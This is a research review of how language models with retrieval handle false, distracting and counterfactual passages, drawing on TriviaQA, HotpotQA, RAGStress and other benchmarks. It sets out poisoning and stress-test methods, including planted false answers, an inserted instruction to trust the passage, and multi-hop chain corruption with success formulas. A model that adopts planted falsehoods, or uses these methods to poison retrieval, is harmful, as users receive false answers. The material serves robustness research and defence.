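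Some answers given without evidence were correct because the model had learned the fact in training, and in most model families this was more common in larger models. PFaithBench counts these answers as errors because the prompt forbids them, but many users would want them. The middle column therefore overstates how often models give a false answer when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

PFaithBench does have false passages as well, though not from SQuAD. They come from ConFiQA, which has a true and a false version of the passage for each question. Gemma 4 31B gave the passage's answer for 85.5% of questions with the true version and 42.1% with the false one. It abstained on 13.3% of the false ones, so in the remaining 45% or so it gave some other answer, presumably often the true one. That is a fair amount of resistance from a model under orders to use only the passage. Whether it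 would carry over to SQuAD is unclear, since many SQuAD questions are about details that a model is unlikely to remember. (Kim and colleagues' comparison of all four benchmarks, which comes later, does include SQuAD with false passages.)

### TriviaQA with a set share of false passages

A real search rarely returns only false passages. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, gave models five retrieved passages per question and had GPT-4 rewrite a fixed share of them. A rewritten passage had to stay on the subject, keep about the same length and still answer the question, only wrongly. They tested GPT-3.5, in its text-davinci-003 version, and Fusion-in-Decoder, the trained reader from before the era of chatbots. The scores are exact match on 256 TriviaQA questions:

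| Passages altered | None | 15% | 25% | 35% | No passages at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.9 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 43.0 | 64.1 |
| GPT-3.5 with detector | 76.2 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 53.1 | |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 61.7 | 54.3 | 48.8 | 35.9 | 4.3 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder with detector | 60.9 | 60.6 | 53.5 | 48.1 | |

GPT-3.5 scored about eight points higher with clean passages than with none, and altering 15% of the passages eliminated that gain. With 35% altered, it scored 21 points lower than with no passages, so it must have missed many questions it could have answered without them.

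Altering 35% of the retrieved passages can corrupt most of those that support the right answer, because many passages don't mention the answer. In a sample of 320 passages that Hong and colleagues retrieved for Natural Questions, only 146 had an answer that could be altered. If that sample is typical, the altered 35% would include about three quarters of the passages that supported the right answer. The proportion may be different on TriviaQA, but there too, altered passages probably outnumbered those that still supported the right answer.

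Hong and colleagues' remedy is a detector, a one-layer network that takes Fusion-in-Decoder's internal representation of each passage and estimates whether the passage is altered. They trained it together with the reader on Natural Questions. For GPT-3.5, they wrote the detector's results into the prompt. This raised GPT-3.5's TriviaQA score by 7 to 10 points when some passages were false and by 4.3 points when none were, so part of the gain must come from something other than detecting false passages, or be chance (4.3 points is 11 questions). With 35% of passages altered, GPT-3.5 with the detector still did worse than it did without passages.

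Asking GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages itself helped by only two or three points. On Natural Questions, its detection was little better than chance, which explains the small gain. It flagged about half of the altered passages, and 18%, 26% and 38% of the passages it flagged were altered when the true shares were 15%, 25% and 35%. The trained detector was right at least 96% of the time when it flagged a passage, but it missed about a third of the altered ones.

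The method used to falsify passages affected GPT-3.5's accuracy but made little difference to Fusion-in-Decoder's. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored 22.7 when 35% of the passages had a simple name swap and 16.0 when GPT-4 had rewritten them. Fusion-in-Decoder scored about 28 in both cases. In a checked sample, 27.5% of the name-swapped passages contained contradictions, compared with none of GPT-4's. Perhaps only GPT-3.5 could detect these contradictions and discount the passages.

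### Random, distracting and false passages compared

In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) used all 11,313 questions in the TriviaQA test set, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They studied three situations, two of which have different names in this report. Their "adversarial" passage is a distractor, written by a language model to resemble the right answer without contradicting it. For example, a question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics is paired with a passage about the first winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Their "conflicting" passage is a counterfactual passage, which supports a wrong answer to the question itself. In the "unanswerable" situation, none of the five passages contains the answer.

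For the first two, they inserted one extra passage among the five and measured the fooled rate, which counts the answers that the model got right with ordinary retrieval but wrong after the insertion. They ran the same test with a passage from an unrelated question.

| Model | Random passage | Distractor | False passage | Planted answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4.8% | 13.5% | 36.9% | 28.6% |
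| Qwen1.5 7B | 2.8% | 9.4% | 31.2% | 23.3% |
| Orca 2 7B | 2.6% | 6.9% | 23.5% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.3% | 4.6% | 20.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.0% | 6.5% | 17.9% | 11.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.8% | 4.5% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.2% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 7.1% |

The false passage lowered accuracy about three to four times as much as the distractor, which lowered it about three times as much as the random passage. The comparison is a little rough because the prompt for random and distracting passages allowed the reply "unanswerable", while false passages were tested with the ordinary prompt. The figures for random and distracting passages also cover only questions whose answer appeared in the original five passages. Still, the differences are large and go the same way for every model. Most of the correct answers lost to a false passage were replaced by the planted one, so the models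 were mostly adopting the falsehood rather than just getting confused.

The gap can be much narrower on other benchmarks. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports accuracy of 35.1% with answerable passages, 22.8% with a conflicting passage and 24.6% with an adversarial one. A model with little knowledge of the subject may have trouble distinguishing a passage that answers the question from one that only comes close.

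For 24% of the TriviaQA questions, none of the five retrieved passages contained the answer. The prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. GPT-4o mini did so 38.9% of the time, answered correctly anyway 8.1% of the time and gave a wrong answer 53.0% of the time. Llama 2 7B gave a wrong answer 94.1% of the time. Gemma 7B correctly abstained most often, at 58.6%, but on Natural Questions it also wrongly abstained on 28.6% of the questions that could be answered from its passages.

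Distractors do far more harm when no passage contains the answer. When one did, Mistral 7B lost 4.6% of its correct answers after a distractor was added. When none did, it lost 51.4% of its correct abstentions after a distractor was added, compared with 29.9% for a random passage. GPT-4o mini's losses rose from 6.5% to 18.2%. Evidently, a true passage protects a model against a merely similar one, which otherwise becomes the best answer available.

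The models were also very poor at reporting contradictions. When prompted to look for conflicts, they reported the planted one in 0.2% to 32.0% of TriviaQA questions, with GPT-4o mini at 8.0%. The GPT-4 models that Ming and colleagues tested averaged 89% on the same kind of task. Park and Lee's models had to find one false passage among five real ones, some of them irrelevant, which is probably much harder than comparing two passages that disagree.

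### The newest TriviaQA results

The models in both studies are old by now. GPT-3.5's text-davinci-003 came out in 2022, and Park and Lee's models are from 2023 and 2024. The most recent TriviaQA figures with false passages are in *FIDES*, from June 2026, and they look much worse:

| Model | Replies that match the planted answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.5% |
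| Qwen3 8B | 76.2% |

In Park and Lee's test, the same percentage was 11.1% for Llama 2 7B and 16.8% for a Mistral model of the same size. The set-up can explain the difference from *FIDES*, but newer models can't, because the difference shows up within the same model families. *FIDES* presents one passage, in which GPT-4 has replaced the answer, with no true passage beside it, and instructs the model to use only the references. Its 8,000 questions were selected because models have strong prior knowledge of the answers, which should make it harder for a false passage to succeed, but the false passage still succeeded most of the time.

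*FIDES* counts an answer as correct when it follows the passage, so its method is meant to raise these percentages. The method compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and amplifies the passage's influence, which brings Qwen3 8B to 91.9%. *FIDES* acknowledges that the method can also make a model follow wrong evidence.

The rise from Llama 2 to Qwen3 suggests that newer small models follow passages more readily, at least under this prompt. The tests included none of the strongest models of 2026. Jin and colleagues test newer methods on TriviaQA and SQuAD, but they use true answers plus distractors there and take their false passages from other datasets.

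### How much harm a passage can do without being false

If a distractor next to a true passage costs only 4% to 14% of TriviaQA answers, it might seem safe to ignore. But Park and Lee's distractors are of one kind, and passages vary enormously in how distracting they are. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give this a number. They show a model the question q with a single irrelevant passage p, tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer, and define

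DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A score of 0 means the model is certain to abstain, and a score of 1 means it is certain to answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, because the probability can be read directly from its output.

Passages with a score above 0.8 count as hard distractors and those below 0.2 as weak ones, and the two kinds were each added to the prompt beside the gold passage. With the gold passage alone, seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered 78.5% to 84.1% of Natural Questions correctly. A weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one by 6 to 11. Larger models lost somewhat less, but Llama 3.3 70B still lost about 6 points with a hard distractor.

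The same passages tended to distract different models, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.76. A better search engine doesn't remove these passages, and those that mislead a good retriever apparently mislead the generator too. Irrelevant passages that ranked higher were more distracting on average, and adding a second ranking step to improve the results made the irrelevant ones near the top even more distracting.

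Some of Amiraz and colleagues' distractors closely resemble false passages. For the question of which film has the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*), one distractor mentions a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B gave *Smokey and the Bandit II* as its answer, even though the gold passage was also in the prompt. The distractor isn't false in the ordinary sense, because it denies the claim. But it contains a wrong answer for the model to copy, unlike Park and Lee's Fields Medal passage, and this may be why some distractors do nearly as much harm as false passages.

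On LRE, a dataset unrelated to the four benchmarks, *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that even a true statement in the prompt lowers every model's accuracy, but a counterfactual one lowers it more. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.4% without context to 22.4% with the counterfactual.

### Why a TriviaQA answer is harder to dislodge

Accuracy falls less on TriviaQA than on most benchmarks, partly because models remember many of the answers. Without passages, GPT-3.5 scored 64.1 on TriviaQA and 32.0 on Natural Questions in Hong and colleagues' test. Amiraz and colleagues found a similar difference when none of a model's five passages was relevant. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 39.8% of those questions on TriviaQA, against 12.8% on Natural Questions. Training on hard distractors raises the TriviaQA figure further, as the section on defences describes.

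Memory can't fully explain why scores fell less on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder scored only 4.3% on TriviaQA and 12.1% on Natural Questions from memory, yet when 35% of the passages were false, it lost 42% of its TriviaQA score and 54% of its Natural Questions score. GPT-3.5 lost 40% and 68%. The passages must also have helped. The most likely reason is that the facts quizzes ask about appear in many Wikipedia articles, so a false passage is often retrieved alongside several true ones.

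True passages seem to protect accuracy more than the model's memory does. *FIDES* chose questions that the models could answer from memory, removed the competing passages and told the models not to use their memory. The models then gave the planted answers at high rates. GPT-3.5 was allowed to use its memory and still did worse with a mixture of passages than with none. So a model that can answer a question from memory may still give a false answer from a passage.

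SQuAD questions come with less true evidence than TriviaQA questions, and models can rely less on memory to answer them. SQuAD supplies only one paragraph that supports each answer, so when Jin and colleagues wanted prompts with several passages, they took the extra paragraphs from other questions. Altering the one supporting paragraph therefore removes all the true evidence, whereas on TriviaQA some would usually be left. A question such as "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" also can't be answered from memory, because it doesn't name the institution.

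The close match between SQuAD's questions and paragraphs partly protected the models Jia and Liang tested, because the added sentence usually matched the question less well than the real one did. But this only protects against text from outside the paragraph. A counterfactual paragraph keeps all of the original wording except the answer, so it matches the question just as well.

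## Why do models follow a false passage, and do stronger models do so less?

Models often repeat a wrong answer from a passage even when they can answer the trivia question from memory. Researchers have tested whether this happens because the prompt instructs the model to use the passage, the model has low confidence in its own answer, the passage is well written and on topic, several passages agree, or the false passage is in a position where it has more influence. The wording of the prompt has the largest measured effect, but it can't be the whole cause, because many current models follow a single false sentence almost every time even without such instructions. Stronger models resist false passages somewhat better on average, with large exceptions, and step-by-step reasoning seems to add little protection.

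### One false sentence under different instructions

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models questions from PopQA, which asks for single facts such as the director of a film. The false passage was one sentence with another name of the right type. For a film by Gus Trikonis, it was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The models saw such sentences in four situations:

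- Document only: the prompt tells the model to use nothing but the document.
- No instruction: the sentence simply stands before the question.
- Model answers first: the model answers from memory, and the next message presents the sentence as a new source that disagrees.
- Own knowledge: the prompt warns that the document may contain errors and tells the model to answer from its own knowledge instead.

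These are the shares of replies that gave the false answer:

| Model | Document only | No instruction | Model answers first | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

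The "document only" and "own knowledge" columns cover 100 questions and the other two about 450.

Under the strict prompt, which told models to use the document, they always followed the false sentence. This fits the high rates in *FIDES* under a similar prompt. But most models followed the sentence almost as often with no instruction, so the instruction isn't the underlying cause. They seem to use any statement placed before a question to answer it.

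The last column shows that GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini could ignore the sentence when the prompt told them to. But that prompt is no use in a real system, because a model that obeys it also ignores true passages.

### Context compliance on Epi-Scale

A practical prompt has to stop a model from following false passages without stopping it from using true ones. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested two attempts at this. The paper uses the term "context compliance" for cases in which the passage determines the answer even though it contradicts what the model learned in training.

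Their test set, Epi-Scale, has 2,250 questions in equal parts from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER. Gemini 2.5 Flash altered the passage for each question in one of four ways: it swapped a name, shifted a date, put in a logical contradiction or added distracting evidence. The same model then answered the questions. Its accuracy was:

| Prompt | Name swap | Contradiction | Date shift | Distractor | Average |
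|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 61.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| Warning about conflicts | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Five-step comparison | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

With unaltered passages, accuracy under the ordinary prompt was 84.9%, so the alterations lowered it by about 22 points. These figures measure accuracy, not how often the model followed a false passage. Gemini scored 18 points higher with altered passages than with none, so many of them must have kept useful evidence. Chen and colleagues make the same point and treat Epi-Scale as a controlled stress test.

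The warning told the model to use the passage as its main evidence if it agreed with well-established facts, and otherwise to go with the more reliable information. This added about 20 points for swapped names and contradictions but only about one for shifted dates and distractors. So in many cases with a plainly false claim, Gemini was already able to give the right answer. A warning helps less when the passage has no single claim the model can recognise as false, and a slightly wrong date may be hard to recognise.

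The five-step prompt has the model state the passage's answer, state its own, compare the two, find the claim behind any conflict and decide. It did best on altered passages but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 84.9% to 67.2%. The harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two kinds was no better than the ordinary prompt's.

In this experiment, Gemini wrote the alterations, answered the questions and, in one variant, judged how strongly each passage contradicted its answer. Chen and colleagues warn that this could bias the results. They checked 200 of the altered passages by hand and found a valid conflict in 92%. They also tested three Claude models, which scored 76.0% to 79.4% with the ordinary prompt, well above Gemini's 63.0%. The gap may exist only because Gemini's alterations work less well on other models.

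In a harsher test, Gemini answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, with the misconception as the only passage. For example, when asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, Gemini was given a passage stating that it does. Accuracy was 15.0%. The test did not include a run without passages, so it is unclear how many of the errors the passages caused.

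### Does uncertainty make a model give in?

Uncertainty does not seem to fully explain why models follow false passages. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the models answered just 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence, and relying on the only available source is reasonable when a model can't otherwise answer. But even on famous subjects, those with the most Wikipedia page views, all the models except Llama followed the sentence 94% to 99% of the time when it was the only text before the question.

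Fame made a difference once the model had given its own answer first. Claude then followed the sentence for 95.3% of the obscure subjects and 71.7% of the famous ones, and Llama for 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini barely changed. Jeripity Venkata fitted this with a logistic regression,

log[ P / (1 − P) ] = α + β · log(views + 1)

where P is the probability that the model follows the sentence. The estimates of β lay between −0.38 and −0.50, so each one-unit rise in the logarithm cut the odds by 31% to 40%. Merely telling Claude or GPT-5.5 "You said ..." in the same message as the false sentence had much less effect than having the model actually answer in an earlier turn.

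In ordinary retrieval the model does not answer before it sees the passage, so what it knows may have little influence on the result. For the same reason, a model's uncertainty does not reliably predict when it will follow a false passage. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models*, asked three models of about 7 billion parameters each question ten times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. This variation poorly predicted whether a passage would change the answer.

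They also found that models followed false passages most often on facts that don't change over time. Llama 2 did so on 78.4% of these, compared with 61.0% of facts that do change. The models could answer only 7% to 13% of these questions correctly from memory, so they usually had no correct knowledge to set against the passage, even though stable facts might be expected to appear more consistently in the training data.

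Memory has more influence on the answer when the models know the facts. For *CUB*, a benchmark of how models use context, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose simple facts that one model had memorised and checked that every other model knew at least 70% of them. The more probability a model gave its own answer before seeing a contradicting passage, the less it tended to follow that passage (rank correlation −0.44). This moderate correlation comes from short synthetic statements, not retrieved text.

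### Why some studies find stubborn models

Earlier research often found the opposite problem, with models ignoring passages and answering from memory. According to Jeripity Venkata, models in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues kept their original answers about 47% of the time, whereas models in a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time.

The usual explanation is the quality of the false text. Longpre and colleagues swapped names, which can leave clues in the text, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes models' stubbornness in earlier studies to crude substitutions. Hong and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since GPT-3.5 did worse with passages rewritten by GPT-4 than with simple name swaps.

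Passage quality can't explain everything, because Jeripity Venkata's sentences were crude too. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a US senator. Llama rejected some of the absurd sentences, but the other models accepted nearly everything. Jeripity Venkata did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same claim, so the experiment supports this part of the explanation only indirectly.

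The models were different as well. Longpre and colleagues used readers that they had trained on similar questions, and such training can teach a reader to remember answers instead of looking them up. Current chat models have had much more practice in using whatever text a user supplies. The studies also disagree about which questions a model "knows", and this alone can change the result a great deal:

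| Study | Knowledge before the passage | False evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeripity Venkata | Models knew 40–62% of answers | One sentence, no instruction | 85–99% followed it |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Models knew 7–13% of the answers tested | Altered Wikipedia text | 45–78% gave in |
| *FIDES* | Questions chosen for strong prior knowledge | One edited passage, strict prompt | 58–76% followed it |
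| *Don't Pick a Winner* | Model had answered every question correctly | Facts from a knowledge graph | 20% wrong |

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports the lowest figure, 20% with a plain reader. The figure rose to 70% with AdaCAD, which amplifies the passage's influence much as *FIDES* does. The more the passage changes the model's predictions, the more AdaCAD amplifies it, so the amplification is strongest when the passage is wrong.

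Models tend to resist false passages in studies that use facts they know well, have them commit to an answer, or leave traces of editing in the passages. They tend to follow false passages in studies that show a single passage and ask for an answer based on it. Most retrieval systems resemble the second kind of study.

Studies of models' internal workings have not produced a simpler explanation. Some researchers identified attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that seemed to favor either the model's memory or the passage. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that later work found the same heads can switch roles when the conflict between memory and passage changes slightly, so adjusting one head may not steer a model reliably.

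### Persuasive wording, agreement and position

The wording of a claim has some effect apart from its content. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,458 false facts in 19 ways and tested them on 18 models. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), emotional appeals and references to an authority were more persuasive than average, and hedged statements ("might be") were less so. A false passage in the confident tone of an encyclopedia is therefore more persuasive than a tentative one.

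The evidence on how agreement between passages affects models is weaker. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study in which models that received 50 to 100 passages per question answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. This suggests that a large amount of text overrides what a model remembers, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of their agreement.

Position seems to matter mainly when passages contradict each other. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples of contradictory text and found a consistent preference for the evidence that came first, which they call a key obstacle to resolving the conflict. The models' internal states contained signs of the contradiction, so part of the problem may be what the models do after detecting it. In *CUB*, by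 contrast, the answer's position within a paragraph was only weakly related to how well models used it.

### RAGStress: five models and four kinds of damage

*RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of stronger and weaker models. It uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, rather than any of the four benchmarks in this report. Unlike those benchmarks, MMLU always shows the model the correct answer among the options, whereas on TriviaQA the model would have to come up with the answer itself.

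Claude 3 Haiku turned each of 14,042 exam questions into a short reference article that states the correct answer. It then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, with four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

- False answer: the article names a wrong option as correct.
- Contradiction: the article asserts a wrong answer in direct conflict with what is known.
- Number error: a figure has a typing mistake, but the article still marks the correct option.
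- Filler: related but supposedly uninformative text replaces the content.

All 182,546 articles went into one collection. For each of 700 questions, the retriever returned the five best matches, and a filter decided which kind of article it could choose from. Together with runs on clean articles, no articles and an unfiltered mixture, this made 15 conditions. The prompt neither ordered the models to trust the articles nor warned them. Averaged over the three levels of severity, accuracy was:

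| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No articles | 78.6% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean articles | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.6% |
| False answer | 74.7% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction | 89.2% | 51.0% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Number error | 96.2% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Filler | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
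| Unfiltered mixture | 95.0% | 82.4% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

The five models are almost equally accurate with clean articles, but 47 points separate the best from the worst when the articles contain false answers. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly from memory than Claude Opus 4.6, but false articles caused it to get far more of them wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 answered the most questions correctly from memory, yet lost nearly half of its accuracy when given false articles. Yang, Ma and Du conclude that a model's accuracy without retrieval does not predict its resistance to false documents.

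That conclusion seems right, but the exact ranking is less certain. The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in each reply as the answer, so it could misread a reply that begins with a sentence. It is also odd that Opus scored below Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 when answering from memory. A Claude model wrote all the false articles, and two of the five models tested are also Claude models.

The finding that filler is harmless also needs a caveat, because the filler articles must usually have kept the right answer. Llama's accuracy rose from 42.3% without articles to 94.0% with filler, which uninformative text could not have caused. The comparison is therefore between articles that assert a wrong answer and articles that still contain the right one.

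In the unfiltered mixture, about 79% of the retrieved articles were damaged, but only half the types of damage introduce a wrong answer. If the retriever returned the types equally often, about two of the five articles were false, one was clean, and the rest mostly still had the right answer. Sonnet 4 still did worse with this mixture than with no articles, while Opus gained 16 points from it.

More severe contradictions did not always lower scores more. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with "moderate" contradictions but about 56% with either subtle or obvious ones. Haiku created the severity levels and no people checked them, so this pattern may reflect how Haiku writes. Still, the result suggests that a test with only obvious contradictions could make a model look safer than it is.

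### Size and instruction tuning

Du and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) found that larger models follow false statements less, as do instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to respond to requests. They tested the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, from 1 to 30 billion parameters, on facts each model had already shown it could recall. After reading a false statement, the model answered two yes/no questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" They counted only cases in which both answers agreed with the statement or both agreed with memory. The context-following rate is the share of these cases in which the answers agreed with the statement, or 1 minus the memorization ratio that Longpre and colleagues use.

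In Du and colleagues' tests, larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed one-sentence claims less often, but Qwen3 models followed them at high rates at every size. Most instruction-tuned models followed the claims less often than their untuned versions, but the tuned Qwen3-8B followed them 10.6 percentage points more often. Qwen3's poor result in *RAGStress* fits this pattern, although the two tests are very different. Du and colleagues did not test retrieved passages, and all their models were much smaller than the leading systems.

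*CUB* also found that instruction-tuned models were less likely to follow simple counterfactual statements. However, *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes models' acceptance of false premises to instruction tuning, and reports that these premises cut accuracy on known facts by 10% to 72%. Instruction tuning covers many kinds of training, so it could well increase resistance to false statements in one model and reduce it in another.

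Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the effect of size more directly. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, or logit. They placed a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before an unfinished sentence on the same fact and measured how much the score of the false word rose:

Δ = logit(word | statement) − logit(word | no statement)

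The average rise fell from 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. These rises multiply the odds relative to an unaffected word by about 16,000 and 10 respectively, so the effect was still considerable in even the largest model. When the preceding text was just a random word, the rise instead grew with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at copying and at rejecting claims that conflict with their knowledge, and that a random word makes no claim to reject. These were older models without instruction tuning.

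Larger models did not always do better. On Epi-Scale, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79.0% with altered passages, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.4%. The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, all released before the second half of 2026. Their results may not hold for later models.

### Does reasoning help?

There is mixed evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps a model resist false claims. On Epi-Scale, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's average by less than one point and lowered the three Claude models' averages by 3 to 5 points. In *RAGStress*, DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 with false answers and better with contradictions.

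Irrelevant or noisy text also hurts the performance of strong models and models that reason. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam and added irrelevant passages to some of the questions. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that cannot reason. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2 on reasoning problems without documents and 53.7 with a mixture of relevant and distracting ones, even though the documents contained what it needed. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks with software tools, reports that reasoning models were less robust than others in most settings. They tended to invent explanations that made the noise seem sensible.

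Some evidence, however, suggests that reasoning models are harder to sway. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* cites experiments in which reasoning models gave in to the majority view of other simulated speakers 3.13% of the time, against up to 19.45% for other models. But in related persuasion experiments, reasoning helped when the model's first answer was right. The same resistance could keep a model from correcting a wrong answer.

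A model's written reasoning may not control its answer. Chen and colleagues inserted a statement into the five-step comparison that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the Claude models' accuracy hardly changed. The statement contains an instruction as well as a false claim, so Gemini may just have followed the instruction. For Claude, the result suggests that the comparison can raise accuracy for some reason other than its written steps.

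### Robustness with ordinary search results

In most of these experiments, researchers plant a falsehood and make sure that the model reads it. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead gave 11 models the Wikipedia passages that two search engines returned for 1,500 questions, a third of them from HotpotQA. They varied the number of passages from 5 to 100 and put them in the original, reversed or random order.

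They measured the no-degradation rate, which is the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer without them. They also measured retrieval size robustness, which is the share of cases in which the answer with a larger number of passages is at least as good as the answer with every smaller number. Their third measure, retrieval order robustness, is 1 − 2σ averaged over all questions and numbers of passages, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across different orders of the passages.

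All 11 models scored above 80% on each measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. These scores are much higher than those with planted falsehoods, as expected when most of the passages are true. Passage order had little effect on average accuracy, though it changed individual answers. Most models did slightly better when the best-ranked passages came last, next to the question.

Larger models answered more questions correctly but did not always score higher on robustness. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored higher on robustness than the 70B version. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a model that already knows many answers has more correct answers to lose when it is given retrieved passages. Mistral Large did worse with passages than without them on about 14% of the questions, and its overall performance was also worse with passages.

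They also tried a prompt that includes the model's own closed-book answer as a draft. This made the models more robust, much as answering first made Jeripity Venkata's models more resistant. But it could also lower the models' best accuracy with retrieval, since a model that keeps its first answer will sometimes keep a wrong one.

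## Are questions that need several documents, such as HotpotQA's, easier to corrupt?

HotpotQA questions are easier to corrupt in some ways and harder in others. When a system searches for the whole question at once, the retriever returns false passages more often on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, the dataset most attack studies use for comparison. The same attack succeeds less often on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions if the system searches step by step. Losing the true evidence lowers accuracy more on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA. The best-known attacks don't target the intermediate steps, because a passage that states a false final answer lets the model skip them.

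### One question, three possible errors

Take the earlier HotpotQA question about the team of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP. One gold passage, about the tournament, names Buddy Hield, and the other gives Hield's team as the Sacramento Kings. A false statement could enter in three places:

| Place | False statement | Next step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament passage | Stephen Curry was the MVP | The system searches for Curry and finds a true passage about him | Golden State Warriors |
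| Passage about Hield | Hield plays for the Chicago Bulls | The system copies the wrong team | Chicago Bulls |
| Extra passage | The MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for the Boston Celtics | The system has no need to identify the player | Boston Celtics |

An error in the tournament passage affects the most later steps, because the system puts the wrong name into its next search and continues from a passage about the wrong player. According to *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (2026), later steps seldom correct such an error and often build a consistent chain around it, in which every cited fact is true of someone or something. Checking only the last step here would not reveal the error, because Curry did play for the Warriors.

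The same error has a less predictable effect when all the passages come from a single search. The prompt then contains a tournament passage that names Curry and a passage about Hield, but nothing about Curry's team. The model might answer "Warriors" from its training data, decline to answer, or reply "Sacramento Kings" because that is the only team in the prompt. That last reply would be scored as correct, even though no valid chain of facts led to it.

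An error in the passage about Hield works much like an error in a TriviaQA passage, since one wrong name leads directly to one wrong answer. The extra passage is different. Neither gold passage contradicts it directly, because neither mentions both the award and the team, so the model has to combine the two to notice the conflict. (A defence that takes a vote among answers from isolated passages has the same problem, as only the false passage answers the whole question.)

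### When two facts are weaker than one

Suppose that each of the two needed facts survives corruption with probability p, independently of the other. The chain then survives with probability p², so facts that each survive 80% of the time give a chain that survives only 64% of the time. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* gives the general formula for k steps, where qᵢ is the chance that the attack succeeds at step i:

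P(chain corrupted) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₖ)

At 30% per step, an attack corrupts 51% of two-step chains and 66% of three-step chains.

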